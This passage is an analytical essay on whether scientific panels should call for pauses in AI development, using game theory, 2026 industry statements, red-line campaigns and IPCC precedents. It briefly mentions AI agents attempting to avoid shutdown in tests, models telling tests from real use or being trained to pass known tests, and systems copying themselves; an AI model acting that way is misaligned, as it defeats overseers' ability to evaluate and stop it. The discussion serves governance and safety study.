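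Individual scientists also have a duty to speak, and they can meet it without the panel. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said that senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. The first post had 172 million views. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). The incident with OpenAI's agents had also alarmed them, so nobody can tell how much Coxon contributed. Still, he was one employee writing in his own name, and few official reports get as much attention.

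Coxon couldn't offer any assurance that other experts agreed with him, but a panel of forty people from rival countries could. This assurance matters most if some developers would stop only if they expected the others to stop as well.

### A signal for stopping together

Suppose two developers must each choose between pausing and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer, and the same values apply to the other with the roles swapped.

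| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Two rival developers do best if they pause together, because they avoid the danger and neither falls behind. A developer that pauses alone loses its business and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

Suppose pausing is worth 4 to a developer if its rival also pauses and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival pauses and 2 if the rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Whether both developers are pausing or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. Two companies that would each prefer a joint pause can therefore keep racing because each doubts that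 the other will stop.

A trusted call to halt might break the deadlock. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will pause. Racing is then worth 2.5 to each and pausing 2, so both race. If a panel's call raises that estimate to 80%, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both stop without any threat or payment. A finding that control methods are lacking would do this less well, because a developer can accept it, know that its rival accepts it too, and still not know whether the rival will stop. A call can name what should stop and when, as leading biologists did in 1974 when they asked colleagues to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments.

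The developers could instead promise each other to pause, but those promises would have little credibility. A developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise a pause and then race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games with this structure. A panel is more credible because it has no model of its own to sell.

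Competition law is another obstacle to a private deal. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies might avoid part of this problem if each responded to a public call for a halt, because they would not have negotiated with one another.

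The threshold is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose a single company that keeps racing leaves all those that paused with nothing. If a company has five rivals, and each is 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%. A public call could help here too, because everyone hears it at once and their decisions are more likely to move together. But a company that respects the panel must also believe that the others will heed it.

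Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first company to build a much more capable system would dominate the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Even a developer certain that its rival will pause gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a call changes nothing without enforcement. It could even make things slightly worse, because a developer inclined to race would learn when the others are likely to stop. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would reduce its value back to 3, and the call would matter again.

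Evidence, like penalties, can change the payoffs. If it convinces a developer that an uncontrollable system would ruin the winner along with everyone else, racing alone becomes much less attractive. If the value of racing alone fell from 3 to 2, a developer would need only an even chance that its rival will pause to justify pausing too. An ordinary finding, which the panels are free to publish, could be as effective here as a call for a halt.

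### What the developers said in 2026

Amodei's September essay and the replies to it suggest which game the developers think they are in. He wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly, and that pacing "does not mean halting". Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Musk also supported Amodei, writing, "Dario is right."

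One company admitted evaluators and another quickly followed, much as the assurance game would predict. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with stopping a training run. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay selling shares to the public. OpenAI did put off its own share offering for the year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News.

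Governments showed less interest. Trump argued that slowing down would hand China an advantage. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no deal between the two presidents. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But the White House took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

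In November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons, which were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. The first reason is a fear of pausing alone. The other two are reasons to doubt that pausing together deserves the highest score in the table. If Amodei ranks a joint pause below careful development, no signal will persuade him to pause, however much he trusts his rivals.

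Amodei modified this position on 6 December. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should stop alone. He thought a global pause was very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but worth attempting.

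So Amodei does seem to prefer a joint pause to a race. That preference fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because a joint pause scores 4 and a race scores 2 in each. His insistence on verification is better evidence of which game he thinks he is in. In an assurance game, a developer that expects the others to pause wants to pause as well, so inspectors mainly provide reassurance. He demands inspections and still doubts that the pause would hold, so he presumably believes that somebody would gain by cheating. He probably sees a full halt involving the United States and China as closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a panel's call would achieve little without enforcement.

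Short delays look more promising. Amodei argued in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much longer the company would wait if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, which suggests investors didn't mind, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

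If a delay is short enough that a company pausing alone gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the required chance that its rival pauses drops from two thirds to one half. A call for a short, precisely defined delay might therefore work among American companies even if a call for an open-ended halt would fail. Anthropic's wider strategy works against such a call, because each new model it releases gives rivals another reason to expect racing. The company tries to stay at the frontier so that others copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages them to race as well.

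A call for a halt would also have to come from someone developers are willing to listen to. In Amodei's three steps, evaluators check the models, while companies and governments set the limits. He has raised the possibility of a global standards body that would test models before release, and 杨 reports that he supports the British prime minister Andy Burnham's effort to establish international oversight of AI safety through the G20. These bodies would test and regulate, which neither AI panel does.

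Karpf doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that lets them in voluntarily. He argues that banks accept supervisors working alongside their staff because the law requires it, and that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Most of the UN panel's members are less likely to be tempted by such jobs, but a company could ignore the panel as easily as it could ignore the evaluators.

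Amodei named one circumstance in which Anthropic would halt voluntarily. If it ever stopped believing that it is possible to build AI safely, he wrote in November, "we would stop". A panel's call might help change that belief, but Anthropic itself would judge whether its belief had changed.

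## The middle position: governments set the conditions, scientists report when they are met

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe development is a sort of pause condition, but Anthropic wrote it and would decide when it applied. People who take the middle position want to separate those two jobs, with governments writing the condition and scientists reporting whether it holds.

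Scientists contribute conditional statements of the form "if governments want to avoid X, then Y must hold." A panel might write, for example, that if governments want to be able to shut down any AI agent within an hour, developers must be able to find every running copy of it. People can accept that statement whether or not they care about shutting agents down, because it describes only what the aim requires. Seneviratne wanted the IPCC to be free to make statements of this kind. The AI panels have no agreed aim to start from, and on the middle view governments should give them one.

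### Mapmakers and navigators

In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on mitigation, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch work out this division of labour in detail. They compare assessors to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Assessors describe several policy pathways, each combining a goal with the means of reaching it, and trace the consequences of each, but they don't choose one.

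Edenhofer and Kowarsch would still find the bare "if X, then Y" too simple. They criticise an arrangement in which politicians set the goals and researchers only look for ways to reach them. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that nobody can judge a goal properly without knowing the consequences of pursuing it. Suppose governments want to keep warming below 2 °C at the lowest cost, and burning crops for energy looks cheap. Growing the crops may push up food prices, and clearing land for them may release carbon. Governments would then have to consider food security too, and might even want to revisit the 2 °C goal. Researchers can't settle that for them, but they can make sure governments know about the problem.

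In the full model, researchers and the people affected first define the problem together. Researchers then explore the pathways, the public debates them and politicians decide. Afterwards, researchers check what the chosen policy did, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

An AI panel could treat pause conditions in the same way. For example, a government might be choosing whether to halt development when AI systems can work unsupervised for a week or when they can do so for a month. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks. If unsupervised work followed the same trend, going from a week to a month would take about two doublings, or roughly eight to fifteen months. An AI panel could tell the government that choosing the month would give developers about that much longer, without favouring either option.

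Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that mapping takes an immense amount of work, and that many governments presumably don't want anyone to evaluate their policies. They also recognise that whoever selects the pathways has power over the outcome, so they want policymakers and other interested groups to help select them. They write that their model already guides the IPCC's mitigation group "to some extent", but Edenhofer is not a neutral judge of this because he helped to lead the group.

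### How governments commissioned the 1.5 °C report

The best precedent is the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, which governments requested in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement. Politics shaped the choice of 1.5 °C as much as science did. Small island states, some of which could lose much of their land to the sea, had campaigned for that limit for years.

The IPCC compared the damage from 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming, and worked out what staying within the lower limit would require. In pathways that stay within it, or exceed it only slightly, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. The IPCC could fairly say that it had prescribed nothing, because governments had supplied the limit and scientists had reported only what meeting it would involve.

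The aftermath was less encouraging. Newspapers and campaigners dropped the "if" and warned that the world had twelve years left. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, which all governments had requested together. Global emissions have risen since. No government had promised to do anything in particular if the IPCC found the world off course. A pause condition would need such a promise, so it would be much more ambitious than the arrangement that produced the 1.5 °C report.

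### Who supplies which number

A little arithmetic shows which parts of the decision belong to scientists. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *r* the share of the risk that a halt would remove, and *C* the cost of the halt. A halt is worth its cost when

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

The table shows how high *p* must be if a halt costs 5 units.

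| Size of the harm (*H*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | A halt is worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50% |

Suppose two ministers agree that *p* is 3%, that a halt would remove half the risk, and that it would have a downside of 5. The first puts the harm at 1,000, so she expects a halt to prevent 15 and favors it. The second puts the harm at 100, so he expects a halt to prevent only 1.5 and opposes it. A better estimate of *p* would bring them to agree only if it fell below 1% or rose above 10%. A panel that could only narrow *p* to between 2% and 8% would therefore give both ministers enough to decide.

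The value of *r* could change the first minister's mind. If a halt would remove only a tenth of the risk, her threshold rises to 5%, so at 3% she should oppose a halt too. How large *r* is is largely a factual matter, which depends on whether developers elsewhere carry on and whether researchers use the extra time well. The UN panel's evidence on this is weak, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel plans a thematic brief on how well governance instruments work.

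So scientists would supply *p* and *r*, along with some of the facts behind *H* and *C*, such as how many people a disaster might kill or how long a halt would delay a treatment. Governments would decide how to weigh those harms against each other. This division isn't complete, because value judgements can also enter into estimates of probability. The formula also uses only averages, and a government that especially fears irreversible disasters might want to halt at a lower *p* than the formula implies.

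A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe *p*. If governments agreed to halt when the risk reached 10%, they would have no way to measure when that happened. They need a substitute that people can check, such as a test result. Governments would state how much risk they will tolerate, and scientists would say which test results would suggest a higher risk. Governments would then adopt those results as the pause condition. Scientists would therefore help to write the condition as well as report on it.

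### Conditions that companies already use

AI companies have made similar promises for several years. Bengio and colleagues call them if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a particular step when a model reaches a capability threshold set beforehand. If a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would tighten its security and monitor use in real time. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that new models had crossed such a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

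A few companies included a halt in their plans. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards met the required standard, and Meta said it would stop development at its own critical tier. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, listed halting as one possible response. Most of the others promised only to withhold a model or add protections.

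These commitments show that a developer can put a pause condition in writing and stay in business. But the company writes the condition, usually runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The plans also rarely quantify acceptable risk, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some and neglected others. An international condition would at least take the decision about acceptable risk away from the companies.

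### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories include both co-chairs of the UN panel, Bengio and Ressa.

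The organisers don't insist on any particular red line, but they give examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and have little to do with halting development. Others concern what AI systems can do. One would prohibit developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them, and another would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

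A useful pause condition would have to take effect before a red line is crossed, while operators could still stop the system but were becoming less able to. A developer that discovers it cannot shut down a system has already crossed the line, and a halt may come too late to help. Several companies build a buffer of this kind into their own thresholds, although Bengio and colleagues report that its size varies.

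Governments look almost certain to miss the deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Secretary-General asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, by late 2027. The next day he was still urging the Security Council to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries negotiating over autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, agreed that month to keep talking for two more years.

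The campaign has had some success in getting people to discuss the idea. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries, and participants at each one identified the same six areas of concern, including loss of control. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But it is much easier to agree that loss of control is unacceptable than to agree on the test result at which American and Chinese companies must stop work.

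### Whether the UN panel could report on an agreed condition

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested that the UN panel publish a thematic brief on which red lines would be technically clear and verifiable, for governments to build on. This would reverse the order of the 1.5 °C precedent, because scientists would propose the lines before governments had said what they wanted to avoid. Critics could also accuse Bengio and Ressa, who signed the call, of using the panel to advance it.

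If governments went first, the process might look like this:

1. During the consultations planned for 2027, governments agree on a pause condition and on what they will do if it holds.
2. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue record the condition in their summary and ask the UN panel to report on it.
3. Independent testers, such as national AI safety institutes, examine the leading models and publish their results.
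4. The panel assesses the results in a thematic brief and states whether the condition holds.

Resolution 79/325 doesn't give the Dialogue power to commission work from the panel, but the panel could accept a request, because the UN General Assembly left it free to decide which briefs are necessary. The Assembly limited the panel to analysing existing research, so its members couldn't test models themselves. If the panel reported only whether the condition was met, and not what should happen next, its brief would probably count as non-prescriptive.

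The resolution is less helpful for agreeing on the condition. Anything governments agree in the 2027 consultations would feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact but would not be binding. Tanner and colleagues add that the Dialogue is currently mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027. If governments agreed on a condition at that meeting, the Dialogue might not exist by the time the panel was ready to report. The General Assembly could solve both problems during the review by renewing the Dialogue and explicitly asking the panel to report on agreed conditions.

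Politics is the bigger obstacle. In September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A pause condition agreed at the UN would be global governance by almost any definition. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, so a condition may be more likely to succeed if the two countries negotiate it directly. They could still ask the UN panel or the Safety Report's writers to assess the evidence.

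### Whether reporting a condition amounts to ordering a halt

If governments had promised to halt development once a condition was met, the panel's members would know that announcing it had been met would trigger the halt. Critics could then say that the panel was in effect calling for a halt.

This objection does not make the arrangement illegitimate, because governments would have chosen the condition and its consequence and could repeal both. Panel members would have no authority to let their own views on a halt decide whether they reported that the condition was met. Scientists already work under rules of this kind when they manage fisheries and decide when to stop medical trials.

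The objection is stronger as a point about pressure on the panel. A company with billions of dollars invested in a training run would have a strong reason to attack the measurements. Panel members might judge the same evidence sufficient or inadequate depending on whether they were more afraid of AI or of a halt. Bengio fears that preferences distort the truth when the two mix, which can happen in a finding with large consequences as well as in a recommendation. Because the panel works by broad consensus, a determined minority might also be able to delay the announcement.

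Governments could reduce the pressure by, for example, promising only to meet within two weeks of the panel's report and decide what to do, instead of committing to an automatic halt. But developers would then have to guess what the governments would decide and whether their rivals would comply. With the payoffs used earlier for two rival developers, each would pause only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to pause too. A properly enforced automatic halt could make them that confident, but a promise to meet probably wouldn't.

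### Whether vague conditions hand the judgement back

The middle position also depends on how precisely governments write the condition. If they agreed to halt when people lost "meaningful human control", the panel would have to decide what "meaningful" meant, and so how much risk was acceptable. The IPCC faced the same problem with the climate convention's word "dangerous", until governments chose a temperature limit. AI has no single measurement that governments could use in the same way.

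Even a numerical condition can leave much undecided, including how much testing is enough. Suppose governments say that operators must be able to stop a system at least 99% of the time. Testers try to stop it 100 times and succeed every time. But a system that failed to stop 2% of the time would still have a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests. To show 99% reliability at the usual 95% level of confidence, testers would need about 300 successes in a row.

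Whether development should halt after those 100 successes depends on who has to prove what. Work continues if the rule is to halt when testers show that a system falls short of 99%, but stops if the rule is to halt unless they show that it reaches 99%. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of Chinese and Western scientists, takes the stricter approach and puts the onus on developers to show that they will not cross a red line. Choosing between the rules means judging whether it is worse to stop work on a system that meets the standard or to continue work on one that doesn't, and on the middle view governments should make that judgment.

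Precise conditions can also fail, because developers can train models to pass a known test, and some models can already distinguish a test from real use. Governments would therefore need to revise the conditions regularly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so in practice governments would ask scientists to do much of the drafting. Governments could still make the important choices if the scientists gave them several versions and explained what each implied, as with the 100 tests and the 300. But diplomats often choose vague wording so that states that disagree can sign the same text. If they did so here, the panel would have to settle the disagreement.

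## Can findings be kept apart from recommendations?

In both the case for restraint and the middle position, scientists establish facts and governments make value judgements. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can separate the two. If nobody can, the panels' refusal to prescribe policy starts to look arbitrary, because their findings would already contain value judgements.

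### Relevant, neutral and prescriptive

The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant and policy-neutral, but never policy-prescriptive. A finding is relevant if it bears on a choice governments face, and prescriptive if it amounts to a recommendation about what to choose. "Neutral" is harder to define, because it could mean that a finding favours no option, that no value judgement went into it, or that nobody with a political interest influenced the wording.

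A finding can be relevant and non-prescriptive without being neutral. The UN panel's finding that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking makes a halt look more attractive, even though the panel didn't tell anyone to halt. Somebody also had to decide what counts as reliable.

In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, the philosophers Brown and Havstad argue that presenting the IPCC as neutral is misleading. They write that even its statement of neutrality came out of political negotiation. They object to the IPCC drawing authority from looking independent while governments shape its text largely out of public view, rather than to politics in the process as such. But they exaggerate governments' influence by describing the full reports as negotiated line by line, when only the summaries are.

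This complaint hardly applies to the AI panels, because no government edits their text, but a related argument does. Brown and Havstad think an institution with great public authority should answer to the public, and one left to govern itself should have less authority. By that standard, the UN panel's freedom from government editing weakens its claim to tell governments what to do.

The General Assembly asked the UN panel for reports that are relevant and non-prescriptive, but it left out the word "neutral". The panel's members later called their mandate "non-political", which is close in meaning.

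### How much evidence is enough

The best-known argument against value-free findings comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Philosophers call it the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error that people take when they draw a conclusion from incomplete evidence. It runs as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
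2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. How bad an error would be is an ethical question.
6. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

Rudner compares a factory test meant to show that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison with one meant to show that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone sensible would demand stronger evidence about the drug, although the statistics are the same. He also wonders how certain the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He would like to know why they thought that level of certainty was high enough, and whether they ever considered the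 question in those terms.

Rudner's argument concerns the moment when a scientist accepts a conclusion. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds the same problem much earlier, in the data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and compared them with a control group. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and arrived at different cancer rates.

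Some of the slides were evidently ambiguous. Classifying too many as cancerous would make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless regulation, while classifying too few would leave people exposed. One of the later readings, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas argues that scientists classifying such slides should consider which error would do more harm, as doctors do when they treat doubtful chest pain as a possible heart attack.

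People who test AI systems face similar choices. Suppose they run an agent 1,000 times and look for attempts to avoid being shut down. They find 12 clear attempts and 30 runs in which the agent's odd behavior could have been an attempt or a mistake. The rate is 1.2% if they leave out the doubtful runs and 4.2% if they count them. A panel that cites one of these figures adopts the testers' decision about the doubtful runs, probably without knowing that they made one.

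### Reporting the odds instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejects Rudner's starting point. He thinks scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that appears to be free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so no single standard of proof can suit it. A scientist who simply "accepts" it has made a decision that belongs to whoever will use the vaccine.

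An AI panel has good reason not to aim its findings at one decision, because readers making different decisions need different degrees of confidence. An insurer, a hospital buying software and a government considering a halt might all read the same sentence about control methods. A panel that gave a probability could serve all three.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 90%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was strong enough. Douglas also argues that estimating the uncertainty moves the value judgement to an earlier step without removing it. She adds that scientists can't always estimate the uncertainty. Researchers who study causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong. For rare diseases nobody knows how often, so the researchers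 can't include an error rate in their calculations.

The philosopher Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) has the best answer to this. If the evidence won't support a probability, scientists can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or say what follows from a certain assumption. They can keep weakening the claim until it is about as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Such a claim could still be wrong, but the doubt is so small that policymakers don't worry about it and scientists don't need to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

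In the shutdown example, the testers could report both 1.2% and 4.2% and explain the difference. This would take one more sentence and be more honest than reporting either figure alone. Betz is right that many seemingly unavoidable value judgements are only careless reporting.

However, this method is less useful when the uncertainty is large. Some models can tell a test from real use, so an agent might try to avoid shutdown far more often in real use than in the testers' 1,000 runs. If the testers widened their range for the real-use rate until they were as sure of it as they are that plutonium is toxic, it might run from nearly zero to nearly 100%. That finding would be free of value judgments, but a minister could do very little with it.

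*Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets (2022)* objects on ethical grounds to hedging. Its no-passing-the-buck principle is that scientists ought to offer their judgement when they can and public debate needs it. The objection matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the UN panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. If the panel reports only what is nearly certain, officials who know less than its members will have to judge the rest.

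Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics that his original argument fails, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case is that advisers have to put their private opinions, however vague or finely graded, into particular words. When the evidence falls between two possible wordings, a panel that chooses one for publication is deciding which way it would be safer to err.

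A fixed, high standard of proof protects a panel from the charge of bending the evidence to suit a cause. But Ahmad Elabbar, writing about the IPCC's assessment of climate impacts, argues that the choice of standard raises a question of justice when some places have much more evidence than others. If researchers have barely studied a region, the evidence of damage there may never meet a high standard, and readers may take the gap to mean that little is wrong. An AI panel with a uniformly high standard could likewise overlook harms in countries where hardly anyone tests AI systems.

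When a panel wants to say something informative about a poorly understood danger, Rudner and Douglas seem to be right that its findings will contain value judgements. That doesn't mean the panel may as well recommend policies such as a halt, because a recommendation contains many more value judgements than a finding does. A pathologist who counts a doubtful slide as cancer because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm has made a value judgement about evidence. To decide whether to ban dioxin, she would also need a view on the jobs at stake, the alternatives and who would pay. Edenhofer and Kowarsch deny that scientists can make value-neutral recommendations even about means.

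Scientists who have served on international panels appear to treat value-free science as an ideal to aim for. Gundersen found this in interviews with IPCC authors for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, though some of their other views, including those on scientists' moral responsibility, fit badly with that ideal. The ideal can still be useful without being fully met if it stops scientists from adding preferences they could have left out.

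### The burning embers

The IPCC has had to separate findings from recommendations in practice, most visibly in a diagram known as the "burning embers". IPCC scientists wanted to help governments decide what counted as "dangerous" climate change, which governments had promised to prevent, without deciding for them. The diagram, drawn for the 2001 assessment, has a vertical bar for each kind of concern, such as more extreme weather or damage to coral reefs and other vulnerable ecosystems. Each bar changes from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises, and the blurred boundaries between the colours represent uncertainty.

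The authors meant to supply the colours and let governments say how much red they would tolerate. But no measurement could settle where yellow became red, so the authors used their own judgement. Some admirers praised them for admitting this.

Governments disagreed about whether the authors had gone too far. A reviewer for the US government thought that even suggesting there was enough evidence to judge what was dangerous came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the colours turned red too late. The argument resumed when the authors updated the work for the 2007 assessment. An American reviewer compared the chapter to theology, while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with the 2 °C limit that European politicians were already discussing.

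The 2007 assessment came out without the diagram after several governments objected to it. The researchers published their update in a scientific journal two years later, and it put serious risks at lower temperatures than the 2001 version had. The IPCC restored the diagram in 2014. Even then, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, asked the authors to remove some dotted lines so that the figure would look scientifically neutral.

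For several years, governments had an official picture of the risks that researchers already thought too mild. No version of the diagram included a recommendation to cut emissions. The dispute was over a judgement of how bad things would be, which is a much smaller step than a recommendation, but it still kept the diagram out of an assessment. The disagreement between the American and German reviewers also suggests that governments draw the line between science and policy in different places, partly according to what they want.

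An AI panel could draw a similar diagram, with bars that turn red as systems become able to work unsupervised for longer. Critics would again object to where the red begins. But no government could remove the diagram before publication, so the panel would have to defend its choice of colours in public afterwards.

### What governments removed in 2014

Governments sometimes object to plain facts as well. In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation. The draft included figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which included China.

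The 1992 climate convention places heavier obligations on a fixed list of developed countries, which doesn't include China. Several developing countries feared that figures sorting countries by income instead would help rich countries shift some of the burden onto them in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The delegates removed the figures from the summary, but the authors kept them in the much longer underlying report.

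John Broome, a philosopher and one of the report's authors, wrote soon afterwards in a blog post that Brown and Havstad quote that the delegates had reached consensus by blurring the wording, and that some passages ended up with very little content. A minister who read only the summary would not have learned how quickly emissions were shifting from rich countries to middle-income ones, which was among the most useful things to know before a new treaty.

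The deleted figures contained no recommendation, and hardly any value judgement beyond the choice of how to group countries. Delegates removed them because of how other governments might use them. So a panel can fully obey the rule against prescribing policy and still have its findings treated as hidden advice. The UN panel has already published comparable figures, citing estimates of the United States' and China's shares of AI computing power. Those shares would matter a great deal in negotiations over who should stop training models. If governments had approved the text line by line, one of them could easily have asked to group the countries differently.

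### Calibrated language

To keep authors' preferences out of their wording, the IPCC relies mainly on a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, which it calls calibrated language. The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly tells its history in *Part IV* of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022). In the first assessment, only the physical scientists used such terms. The IPCC tried to standardise them for the 2001 assessment, and after an outside review in 2010 it adopted one system for all its working groups.

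Authors begin by judging how much evidence there is, how good and consistent it is, and how far experts agree about it. They combine these judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence allows them to estimate a probability, they can also use a term from a second scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
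| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Betz recommends roughly this, and his main example is the IPCC's guidance. The guidance describes six states of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to being able to give a full probability distribution, and matches each with the kind of statement it can support. Authors who know only whether a quantity will rise or fall should report only the direction.

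A scale like this would have helped the UN panel, which stated its finding on control methods more strongly in its executive summary than in its governance chapter. If its members had needed to attach a confidence level to a single statement of the finding, someone would probably have noticed the difference.

The scale can itself mislead readers. In 2013 the IPCC judged it "very unlikely" that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6 °C. Most people would find that reassuring, but the term allows a chance of up to one in ten, and few would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Pearce and Mahony report in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that readers outside science often don't fully understand the terms. A panel that called losing control of AI "very unlikely" could mislead people badly even if it used the scale correctly.

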